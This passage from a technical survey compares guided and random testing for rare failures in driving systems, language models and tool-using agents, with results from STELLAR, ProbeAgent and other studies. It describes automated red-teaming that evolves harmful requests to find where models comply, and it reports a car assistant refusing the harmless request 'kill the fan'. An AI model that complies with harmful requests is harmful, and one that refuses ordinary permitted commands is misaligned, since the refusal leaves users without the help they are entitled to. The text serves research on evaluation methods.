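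Some of the guided estimates may have missed failures. For a system that steers by camera, all four guided estimates were lower than the random ones. The largest gap was between a guided estimate of 19 dangerous events per 100,000 runs and a random estimate of 43, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, but a proposal distribution that misses a failure region would also produce low estimates with small standard errors.

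Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later used adaptive importance sampling to estimate the failure rate of OpenPilot, a commercial driving system. Such estimates are unusual, since most studies in the survey by Zhong and colleagues look for failures rather than measure how often they occur.

The largest gains come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). In the simulation, other vehicles behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network. Almost all moments in ordinary traffic contain no information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones, leaving out more than 99% of the simulated time steps.

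On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary drives of 400 metres. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, would take 190 million random tests. The guided method took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Its trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but the crashes had unequal weights in the estimate, which eliminated about nine tenths of the potential reduction in tests.

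Feng and colleagues also had a problem with missed failures. When they trained the network on data from its own changing behaviour, it learned to avoid some kinds of crash and underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by training it on data from a fixed policy that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They also tested a real car on two test tracks, adding virtual vehicles to what it perceived. Its estimated crash rate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and they estimated a speed-up of about 100,000 times. However, they used a simplified traffic model for these tests, and they calculated the number of random tests in the comparison, 20 million or more, without running them.

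### Charging for the guide

None of the three studies included the full cost of training the guide in its main comparison.

| Study | Main result against random sampling | Cost of training the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 14 and 34 times fewer runs for a rate | Left out of the run counts; included in a separate comparison of hours |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events | 500,000 or 20,000 runs, left out |
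| Feng and colleagues | About 2,100 times fewer tests | Left out |

Uesato and colleagues included training time when they measured how long it took to find a failure, and the search was still 27 times faster than random sampling for the car and 61 times faster for the robot. But the network learned from 150,000 earlier runs of the car and 200,000 of the robot. These required no extra simulation only because the developers had already needed them to train the agents. An outside tester without those records would need more runs to recreate them than to find a failure by random sampling, which takes 1,000 runs for the car and 110,000 for the robot, though a smaller set of records might have been enough.

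In the experiments by O'Kelly and colleagues, random sampling can beat guided search once training runs are counted. With a car that didn't use a camera, they used 500,000 runs to find the proposal and 100,000 to make the estimate. For the rarest event they tabulated, the standard error was 8.9 per million. Scaling their baseline from 1.3 million random runs to 600,000 gives a standard error of about 4.6 per million, so random sampling would have been more precise for the same total number of runs, as it would have been for the other three events in that table. With the camera-based car, training took only 20,000 runs, and the guided estimates remained more precise for the three rarer events.

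In the highway experiment by Feng and colleagues, training the traffic is unlikely to cancel the gain, because to do so it would have to use about as much computation as 190 million test drives. Testing a second driving system with the same traffic, without further training, was again about 1,000 times faster than random sampling.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers began to apply these methods to language models in 2025 and 2026. Most of this work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words produces a particular kind of output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero for very rare outputs.

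Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use a copy of the model as the proposal. They train the copy to produce the rare output more often, then weight each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the copy. They tested more than 300 rare events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In the setting easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. This figure accounts for training the copy.

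The individual estimates were still rough. For events this rare on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates, each made with 128 samples, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across the events. The outputs were also short, and the method gets harder to use as outputs get longer, because the weight of a text is the product of a ratio for every token, or word fragment. If each ratio were 1.05, the weight would be about 17,000 after 200 tokens, and an agent's conversation can contain thousands of tokens.

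Splitting avoids these ratios. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) pauses many partly written answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. Suppose 100 answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look worrying. The program draws 50 copies from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them, so each harmless copy gets 0.0196 and each worrying one gets 0.0004. It then continues all 100 copies with the original model.

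The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues group the answers using the model's internal activity, which requires no extra training, and report that their method is more efficient than direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses splitting, but applies it to the model's internal activity.

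A tester could apply splitting to the airline agent by saving the conversation and the database partway through, then continuing several times from each worrying point. The tester would need a score for partial conversations, but not the probability of every word. The language-model studies above don't test an agent with tools in this way. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, who cite rare-event simulation as a precedent for their airline tests, also say that none of the earlier methods they cite were used to study language-model agents.

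### Why random sampling ties elsewhere

The driving and unit-test comparisons in earlier sections found much smaller gains or none, partly because their failures or targets were less rare. A guided search can at best make every run fail, so it can find a first failure at most 1/θ times faster than random sampling. That limit is about 14 for the CARLA controller that failed on 7.2% of random tests, and 110,000 for the robot that fell once in 110,000 runs.

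A random sampling baseline is also easier to check when θ is known, because a formula gives the number of runs it needs. Feng and colleagues could calculate the 190 million tests from the crash rate and the required precision. If a random baseline takes far more runs than the formula gives, something is probably wrong with its code or oracle, as with the collision setting that hid crashes in the MORLOT comparison. Testers can do the same check when failures are common.

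But beating random sampling doesn't show that a complicated guide is necessary. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying starting poses on which the robot had failed during training, which requires no learned predictor. This reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 10,000, although it found no failures for one of the five robots. The predictor still needed far fewer runs, 33, and beating replay is a stronger argument for using it than beating random sampling.

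Importance sampling is hard to use on agents mainly because it requires the probability of each configuration in normal use. Driving researchers can estimate this from recorded traffic, but most agent tests have no similar data on customers' requests or tool failures. The 20% fault probability that Rabanser and colleagues used, for example, is a test setting. If payment timeouts in the airline example are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and adding runs won't correct the error.

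Adversarial users make the rate even less certain. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a language model violates a safety policy when a given fraction of its users are adversarial. If adversarial users succeed in 1% of their turns and nobody else causes violations, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000 turns when adversarial users account for 0.1% of turns, and 1 in 10,000 when they account for 1%.

If a tester records the probability with which the program drew each configuration, they can recalculate the weights without running the agent again when logs from real use show how common timeouts are. This isn't possible for a search that always picks the configuration with the best score, because it never draws from a known distribution.

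Many current agents fail often enough that these methods are unnecessary. GPT-4o has a 39% failure rate on the τ-bench retail tasks, and at that rate about 160 independent random runs are enough to estimate θ to within 10%.

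## Experiments on language-model applications and agents

In 2026 several research groups applied guided testing to language models and agents. Sorokin and colleagues evolve requests to chatbots and in-car assistants. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues use a language model to plan questions for an assistant that answers questions about meetings. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues select tasks for an agent from an existing benchmark. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues build new tasks around an agent's earlier failures.

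| Study | Systems tested | What varies | Unguided baseline | Budget | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin and colleagues | Five systems with various models, 18 set-ups in all | Features of one request | Random and combinatorial testing | 2 hours | 6 |
| Khairy and colleagues | Meeting assistants | Question about a transcript | Random choice of question type | 200 questions | 3 on each of 5 transcripts |
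| Asgari and colleagues | 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks | Which tasks to run | Random choice of tasks | 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks | 100 for methods that involve chance |
| Huang and colleagues | 22 agents | Task, data, files and output format | None in the main experiments | 347 generated environments in all | 3 runs per environment |

Only Asgari and Huang and their colleagues test agents that use tools over many steps. The other two studies test systems that respond to a single request.

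### How STELLAR turns numbers into requests

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) introduced the basic evolutionary method and reported that it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. The extended study reran the method on newer models, added car-control assistants and tried two variants that search for more diverse failures.

Evolutionary search recombines numbers, so STELLAR encodes every feature as a number. If a feature's values have a natural order, STELLAR numbers them from zero and divides each number by how many values there are. With possible ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, or 0.25. If the values have no order, STELLAR numbers them without dividing, so hospital, bar and restaurant become 0, 1 and 2.

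Crossover and mutation usually change an ordered feature to a nearby number, so a rating of 4 is likely to become 4.5. For an unordered feature, they swap or redraw the whole value, because values such as bar, hospital and restaurant have no numbers between them. Each feature has a 12% chance of mutating in the safety tests (8 features), 7% in navigation (13 features) and 5% in car control (18 features), so each new request has about one mutated feature on average.

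The program then puts the values into a prompt for a second language model, which writes the request. For navigation, the prompt also contains ten example requests, five handwritten and five retrieved from a public dataset, and sets a 12-word limit. A polite request for an Italian bar rated 4 became "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". If a new request is too similar to an existing one, the program discards it and breeds another.

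The safety tests send models requests for harmful help and check whether the models comply. The navigation tests use an open-source assistant and an industrial one from the carmaker BMW. A program scores how well the recommended venue matches the request, a language model scores the wording of the reply, and the run fails if either score is below 0.75. The car-control tests, again with one open-source and one BMW system, work similarly, but the program compares the final state of windows, lights and heating with the state the user wanted and checks whether the assistant changed anything else.

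Sorokin and colleagues report more than a million tests in total. Their 18 set-ups amount to 576 two-hour campaigns, which matches the 48 days of computing they report. At about 900 tests per campaign, however, the total would be only about 520,000. The larger figure may include preliminary runs.

### Failures found in two hours

The table gives the average number of failures per campaign for the basic STELLAR method and two methods that ignore earlier results. Combinatorial testing tries to cover every combination of values for any four features.

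| System and model | STELLAR | Combinatorial | Random | STELLAR / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 27 | 21 | 4.3 |
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 | 194 | 198 | 2.1 |
| Safety, Gemma4-E4B | 99 | 56 | 51 | 1.9 |
| Safety, GPT-4o | 216 | 79 | 77 | 2.8 |
| Safety, GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 21 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Safety, Qwen 3-8B | 269 | 121 | 96 | 2.8 |
| Open navigation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 72 | 71 | 2.1 |
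| Open navigation, GPT-4o | 47 | 22 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Open navigation, GPT-5 | 209 | 49 | 56 | 3.7 |
| BMW navigation, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 245 | 144 | 148 | 1.7 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-4o | 152 | 97 | 103 | 1.5 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-5 | 191 | 126 | 123 | 1.6 |
| Open car control, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56 | 46 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Open car control, GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Open car control, GPT-5 | 133 | 66 | 40 | 3.3 |

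STELLAR found more failures than random testing in all 15 of these set-ups, typically nearly three times as many. Every method had two hours, which for STELLAR included the time spent choosing tests.

Most of these gaps are large compared with the variation between campaigns. In the safety tests of GPT-4o, the standard deviation was 17 failures for STELLAR and 8 for random testing. The gap is less clear for the open navigation assistant with GPT-4o, where STELLAR averaged 47 failures with a standard deviation of 24, and random testing averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 3. An unlucky guided campaign there could do no better than a random one.

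The advantage of guided search tended to be larger where random testing found fewer failures, as Giamattei and colleagues had noticed in driving tests. In the four set-ups where random testing found more than 100 failures, STELLAR found at most 2.1 times as many. In the five where random testing found fewer than 25, STELLAR found 2.2 to 7.5 times as many.

On the open car-control assistant, STELLAR found 3.3 to 4.3 times as many failures as random testing, but only 1.2 to 2.0 times as many as combinatorial testing. Combinatorial testing found 1.6 to 3.2 times as many as random testing without learning from any result. If Sorokin and colleagues had compared STELLAR only with random testing, feedback would have seemed to explain its whole advantage.

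### Fewer failures, but more kinds

Basic STELLAR's later requests tend to resemble its earlier failures. The two new variants, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, keep an archive of failures and reward requests that differ from everything in it. They also regularly replace some of the lowest-scoring members of the population. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one farthest from the archive. This selection method is adaptive random testing, used here within an evolutionary search.

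These changes reduce the number of failures the search finds for the same reason that they add variety. A randomly drawn replacement fails about as often as any other random request, while the test it replaces could have been used to generate more failing tests. The reward for distance can also keep an unusual request in the search even if the assistant handles it well.

In the safety tests of GPT-4o, the basic method found an average of 216 failures, while STELLAR-D found 96 and STELLAR-DS found 114. The basic method covered 58% of the failure clusters. STELLAR-D covered 74% and STELLAR-DS covered 69%, close to the 76% for random testing. Averaged over all systems, STELLAR-DS and random testing both covered 78%, and the basic method covered 72%.

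STELLAR-DS found 1.6 times as many failures as random testing in the median set-up, and its failures were as varied. On the two BMW assistants, all methods covered at least 94% of clusters on average, so coverage can't be used to distinguish them there.

A cluster is not necessarily a distinct failure mode. A BMW expert reviewed the clusters for the company's car-control prototype with GPT-5 and merged them into six types. In the most common type, the assistant carried out only part of a request. In a rarer one, it refused a request that included "kill the fan", probably because it mistook the slang for malicious input.

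### Where guidance did not win

The same BMW prototype is the clearest case where guidance did not help. The table shows the average number of failures for the diversified variants and the two unguided methods.

| Model | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 123 | 133 | 146 | 121 |
| GPT-4o | 293 | 278 | 232 | 281 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 32 |

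Sorokin and colleagues report that no guided method, including basic STELLAR, was significantly better than random testing with Kimi-K2-Thinking or GPT-5. They claim a significant advantage for all three guided methods with GPT-4o, but by their own figures STELLAR-DS found slightly fewer failures on average than random testing.

With GPT-4o, nearly a third of random requests failed, so search had little room for improvement. That does not explain the GPT-5 result, because only about 3.5% of random requests failed there. Scattered failures, or failures that the fitness scores don't predict, would explain it, but the study tested neither possibility. On BMW's navigation assistant, basic STELLAR had a significant advantage over unguided testing, but the diversified variants again did not.

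### Planning questions about meetings

Khairy and colleagues' system uses a language model instead of evolution to learn from earlier results. Each run has 20 rounds of ten questions about one meeting transcript. A planner model reads the results of earlier questions and picks mental operations to test next, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. The planner never sees the transcript. A second model reads it and writes the questions, and a filter removes any that the transcript can't answer.

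A language-model judge called MARC grades the assistant's answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A grade of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure.

The program helps the planner by giving each operation a score:

score = failure rate so far + √(ln N / k),

where N is the number of questions asked so far and k is the number that tested this operation. A near miss counts as half a failure. After 100 questions, an operation with two failures in 20 questions scores 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58, while one with no failures in three questions scores 1.24. The second term directs attention to operations that the program has hardly tried.

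Khairy and colleagues compared the full system with five alternatives. The last column assumes that every run used all 200 questions.

| Method | Questions that exposed a failure | Million tokens per failure | Minutes per run | Failures per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% | 2.14 | 34.5 | 0.41 |
| Random operations, no planner | 2.9% | 5.27 | 14.6 | 0.40 |
| Planner without the scores | 6.2% | 2.27 | 33.1 | 0.37 |
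| Grading faithfulness only | 5.2% | 3.86 | 34.1 | 0.30 |
| All 200 questions written in one call | 4.5% | 3.93 | 6.1 | 1.48 |
| One question at a time | 6.5% | 3.05 | 153.3 | 0.08 |

The full system found about 14 failures per run, compared with about six for the random version. On each of the five transcripts, the full system found between 1.6 and 3.3 times as many failures. Both versions used about 30 million tokens per run, so the full system also found about 2.5 times as many failures per token.

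However, the two versions found failures at almost the same rate per minute. If the random version kept producing new questions, a tester with 35 minutes could run it more than twice and find about as many failures, but this would use about 70 million tokens. The better choice depends on whether the tester is short of time or money.

Writing all 200 questions in a single call, without feedback, exposed more failures than choosing operations at random. The random version may be a weak baseline, because it makes the question writer test operations poorly suited to the transcript. The full system exposed 2.5 times as many failures as the random version, but 1.6 times as many as the single call. The single call was by far the fastest method, although the failures it exposed were slightly milder.

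Updating the plan after every question instead of every ten made no significant difference to the failure rate and took more than four times as long. This helps agent testers because a search that updates its plan in batches can run many tests at once. With only five transcripts, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The planner seems to learn, since both versions found less than one failure on average in their first ten questions and the gap opened later. Khairy and colleagues report that the planner had found 3.5 times as many failures as the random version by round 15. That is hard to reconcile with the final ratio of 2.5 unless the random version narrowed the gap quickly in the last five rounds.

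### Predicting difficulty before any run

Asgari and colleagues guide their tests without any feedback. Their most successful method uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate each benchmark task from 1 to 4 on five kinds of difficulty. For software repair tasks, these include how hard the fault is to locate and how much code has to change. The method then standardises the ratings, adds them up and picks the tasks with the highest totals.

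The method does not use the tested agent's results to choose tasks, and it puts them in the same order for every agent. Its success is therefore evidence that a language model can recognise hard tasks in advance, but it does not show that learning from earlier runs helps.

The researchers used published results instead of running any agents, and counted how many failures each method would have found with 20% of the tasks. The table gives medians across agents for nine benchmarks. The tenth benchmark is a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs.

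| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random | Longest tasks | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 | 88.6 | 106.5 | 109.0 |
| USACO | 62 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 18 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| τ-bench airline | 10 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
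| GAIA | 33 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 30.3 | 41.0 | 44.0 |

Selecting tasks by predicted difficulty found nearly twice as many failures as random selection on SWE-bench Verified, but only 14% to 45% more on the other benchmarks in the table. High failure rates partly explain the smaller gains. On CORE-Bench Hard, the median agent fails 77% of tasks, so no method could find more than about 1.3 times as many failures as random selection.

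Choosing the tasks with the longest descriptions, which cost nothing and needed no language model, achieved most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and Online-Mind2Web. On SWE-bench Verified it achieved only about a quarter of the gain, and on TerminalBench it did worse than random selection.

Choosing tasks for the variety of their wording usually did worse than random selection too. Two versions of this method describe each task by its distinctive words and repeatedly pick the task least like those already chosen. Both found fewer failures than random selection on nine of the ten benchmarks, probably because an unusually worded task is not necessarily a hard one. Adaptive random testing, which used a neural network to measure how much tasks differ, roughly tied with random selection.

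Round Robin, a clustering method, worked better. It groups similar tasks and takes one from each group in turn, preferring tasks with varied wording and a logged error. It found 40.7 failures on SWE-bench Verified.

Hard tasks also cost more because agents work on them for longer. The next table compares the cost per failure on the two benchmarks for which Asgari and colleagues report detailed costs. The difficulty formula uses text features, such as length and the number of files mentioned, instead of a language model.

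| Selection at 20% of tasks | Verified: failures and cost | Per failure | Multilingual: failures and cost | Per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 for $45 | $1.64 | 19.0 for $37 | $1.95 |
| Round Robin | 40.7 for $57 | $1.40 | 24.8 for $46 | $1.85 |
| Difficulty formula | 34.0 for $61 | $1.79 | 27.0 for $40 | $1.48 |
| Language-model prediction | 53.0 for $80 | $1.51 | 26.0 for $61 | $2.35 |

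For $80, a tester could run about 178 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and find about 49 failures, almost as many as the 53 found by using the language model's ratings to predict failures. On the multilingual benchmark, a tester with $61 would find about 30 failures by random selection and 26 by prediction. The ratings cost about $8 for SWE-bench Verified, and a tester can reuse them for every later agent.

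The tasks that expose the most failures are a poor sample for estimating the overall success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, selecting tasks by the language-model prediction gave a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. Category Partition groups tasks by features such as source project and length, then takes one task from each group in turn. This reduced the error to 1.8 points. However, the method ignores group size, so it lacks the guarantee of proportional allocation. On the programming contests in USACO, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

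### Building new environments around a failure

Huang and colleagues change much more of the environment than the other studies. They start with 14 tasks from ten benchmarks that the tested agent has already failed. A language model builds a variation of a task with its own files, instructions and automatic checker. If the agent fails the variation, another model proposes a cause and builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or output format.

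Suppose an agent adds up a table correctly but stops before saving the report. In a sibling task, the agent might have to query a database and save the answer in another format. If it again stops before saving, that supports the explanation.

The system collected 1,244 failures from 22 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that controls it, and produced 536 descriptions of shared errors. These numbers don't show how much the guidance contributed, because the main experiments include no campaign in which the same system builds tasks without using earlier failures. Huang and colleagues caution that their counts are "not matched comparisons". They define a suitable measure for such a comparison, which is the number of distinct, well-supported failure modes found within a fixed budget that includes building and checking the tests.

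The sibling tests offer evidence on whether finding one failure helps to find the next. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 48 recurred in none of their siblings, 26 in some but fewer than two thirds, and 20 in at least two thirds. The other 25 had too few siblings to judge. So some failures have neighbours that a search could find, but many seem isolated, at least when a language model is used to determine what counts as a neighbour.

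Even the recurrences may overstate how often an error repeats. The system runs an agent up to three times on a sibling and requires only one recurrence. An error that appears by chance in 20% of runs would appear at least once in three runs 49% of the time. To accept the explanation, a tester would also need to know how often the same error appears in unrelated tasks.

### When the search learns the judge's mistakes

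In the safety tests by Sorokin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini grades the answers during the search and afterwards decides which count as failures. The two jobs use different prompts, but if the model misgrades an answer the first time, it may well do so again. A guided search can then concentrate on requests whose answers the model misgrades.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of requests, whether or not they contain slang, and the judge catches 80% of these failures. The judge also wrongly marks as failures half of the correct answers to slang requests, which make up a tenth of all requests. In 900 random tests, it reports 79 failures, of which 36 are real. If a search learns to send only slang requests, the judge reports 464 failures in 900 tests, almost six times as many, but still only 36 are real.

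The judge in this study makes mistakes. Sorokin and colleagues measured the judge's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported failures that are real) and recall (the share of real failures that the judge reports). The score was 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.71 means 29% of the reported failures are false.

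The car-control results suggest that judge errors do not explain all of STELLAR's advantage. In those tests, the judge agreed closely with people, a program checked the state of the car, and STELLAR still found more than three times as many failures as random testing on the open assistant. The safety tests have no such independent check. A tester could add one by having people grade a sample of failures from each method without telling them which method found each failure. If people confirm a much smaller share of the failures from guided search, then judge errors account for part of its advantage.

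Khairy and colleagues hide the planner's reasoning from their judge so that it can't influence the grades. The planner can still exploit the judge, because it receives the grades and can learn which answers get low ones. On a separate set of answers, the judge's precision was 0.85. However, a third of those answers were deliberately damaged and another third came from a weaker model with length limits, so real failures were much more common than in the search.

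At low failure rates, even a few false alarms matter. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of all questions as failures, about four of the random version's six failures and four of the full system's 14 would be false alarms. The planner's real advantage would then be larger than reported, at ten failures to two. But if the planner had learned to provoke false alarms, its real advantage would be smaller. The published precision isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

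Automatic checkers also make mistakes, especially when a language model writes them. Huang and colleagues required each new test to pass a reference solution and fail an agent that did nothing. A reviewing model still rejected 638 of the 1,102 versions that met both conditions. Often the test rewarded a shortcut, which hides failures. In other cases the checker required something the instructions didn't mention, or the instructions were impossible to follow. A guided search would tend to select tests with these last two faults, as it would tests with wrong answer keys.

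The request can also be at fault. One of the six failure types in BMW's car-control prototype involves incomplete requests, such as "turn the headlights" without "on" or "off". The headlights were expected to be on, but the assistant kept them off. The example for another type shows the assistant closing windows that the user supposedly never mentioned. The same reply is used to illustrate a third type, but there the quoted request complains about open windows, so at least one of these examples seems to be mislabelled.

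Asgari and colleagues largely avoid using the same judge to guide the search and grade its results, because they use the benchmarks' own checks to determine whether an agent failed. But they include all 50 τ-bench airline tasks, even the 24 that Rabanser and colleagues left out because of known flaws, so some of the failures on that benchmark are probably due to faults in the tests.

### Informed baselines and older models

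Random testing in these studies already uses a lot of knowledge. In the safety tests, a random draw picks a category of harm, a style of persuasion and other features, and the generator receives five real malicious requests as examples. When Khairy and colleagues remove the planner, they keep the question writer, the filter and the check for repeated questions. Sharing these parts keeps the comparison fair, but a tester might gain more from replacing a plain list of test questions with one of these random versions than from adding the search afterwards.

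The choice of models also affects the size of the advantage. Sorokin and colleagues left out several small models because they failed more than 90% of navigation requests, and at that rate no search could find more than 1.1 times as many failures as random testing. Many of the models they kept, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, as are the GPT-4.1 models in the meeting study.

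Guided search may have a larger advantage over random testing on newer models if they fail less often. In the safety tests, STELLAR found 2.1 times as many failures as random testing on DeepSeek-V2-16B and 4.3 times as many on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when a model rarely fails, the search also has fewer failures to learn from, as may have happened with BMW's GPT-5 prototype.

Huang and colleagues test the most recent models of the four studies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. When they ran 15 agents on the same five environments, failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for the small GPT-5.4-nano. They had chosen these environments to separate the agents, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The experiment also did not include a random search for comparison. The next section covers bandit allocation on airline tasks, which does make that comparison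 for an agent with tools.

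## How the number of failures found grows with the budget

A method that finds more failures than another at one budget can find fewer at ten times that budget, so a fair comparison needs the whole discovery curve, which shows the number of failures found at each budget. For random sampling, the probability of each failure mode determines this curve.

### Why each new failure mode costs more

The formula for finding at least one failure works for a single failure mode too. If a random run shows the mode with probability p, n independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding up these probabilities over all modes gives the expected number found:

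S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n],

where pᵢ is the probability of mode i. Böhme and Paul credit Duran and Ntafos with an early version of this formula. The runs have to be independent, but the modes don't, and one run can show several of them. The formula also works for an agent that can pass and fail on the same configuration, because pᵢ covers both the draw of the configuration and the agent's own randomness.

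Suppose the airline agent has four failure modes with very different probabilities. The table shows the chance of finding each one.

| Probability of the mode per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Expected number of modes found | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Finding each additional failure mode takes about ten times as many runs. At the leaderboard's prices, 100 runs cost between $21 and $361, and 10,000 runs cost between about $2,100 and $36,000.

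This curve depends on how likely each failure mode is, not just on the agent's overall failure rate. If a run shows at most one mode, the four probabilities add up to a failure rate of 11.1%. An agent with the same failure rate but four equally likely modes would show, on average, 3.8 of them in the first 100 runs.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester doesn't know the probabilities in advance, but the results contain a clue. If many failure modes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good–Turing formula turns this into a number:

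chance that the next run shows a new mode ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once in n runs. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed such estimates while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula* describes the same formula as a way to estimate the probability that a sample has missed some species in a population.

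A mode with probability p appears exactly once in n runs with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all modes and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). If each run shows at most one mode, this is also the chance that run n shows a mode not seen in the previous n − 1 runs. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but for run n rather than run n + 1.

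Suppose 1,000 random runs of the airline agent turn up nine failure modes, three of them only once. The next run then has about a 0.3% chance of showing a new mode. At that rate, finding another mode takes about 333 runs, or $70 to $1,200 at the airline agent's prices. A common estimate from ecology for the number of modes not yet found is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If two of the nine appeared twice, this gives about two more modes. The estimate tends to be too low because it can't account for modes too rare to appear in the sample.

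The estimate also depends on how finely the tester groups failures. If 60 of the 1,000 runs failed and the tester treats every failure as its own mode, the estimate rises from 0.3% to 6%, which is the failure rate.

Small counts also make the estimate unreliable. In the example with four modes, about 57% of 1,000-run campaigns contain no mode seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Yet the rarest mode is missing from 90% of campaigns. To forecast failures at a much larger scale, a tester has to assume something about modes that haven't appeared, and more careful statistics can't remove that assumption.

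### Testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed borrowing a set of such methods from ecology. Ecologists catch a limited number of insects in a forest, sort them into species and estimate how many species they have missed. In software testing, each test input corresponds to an insect, and a species can be a bug, a path through the program or anything else the tester wants to discover. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry information about those still missing.

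The framework is meant to answer questions such as how complete a campaign is and how many more tests it needs to reach a given target. Böhme points out that Google's OSS-Fuzz service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects and gave each project roughly the same time. Some campaigns stopped making progress after a few hours, while others kept making progress for days. A company that tests several agents could move its budget to the agent with the highest estimated chance of revealing a new failure mode.

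This framework can also use passing runs. Suppose 1,000 random airline runs all pass, but 40 of them each have a sequence of tool calls that no other run has. The next run then has about a 4% chance of showing a new sequence, so its chance of failing in a new sequence is at most about 4%. But for random sampling, the formula for a first failure gives a tighter limit. After 1,000 passes, a tester can be 95% confident that θ is below 0.3%. The 4% limit also doesn't cover failures within sequences already seen, such as refunding the wrong amount with the right tool.

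All these estimates assume that every run comes from the same distribution, and guided search violates that assumption. If a search reruns every failure to confirm it, each confirmed mode appears at least twice, and the estimate can fall to zero even if many modes remain undiscovered. The estimate can also be too low when a search has just reached a new region, because its next runs may reveal far more than its earlier ones did.

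Böhme calls this adaptive bias and tested its effect by running AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. Two estimates and one forecast had fairly low bias and high precision, and they improved as the campaigns generated more inputs. These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for a few hundred agent runs. Fuzzers often run more than a thousand inputs a second, so even a short campaign produces far more data. An agent tester can avoid adaptive bias by setting aside part of the budget for random runs and calculating the estimate from those runs alone. The estimate then applies to random sampling, not to the search.

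### Each new bug takes a multiple of the machines

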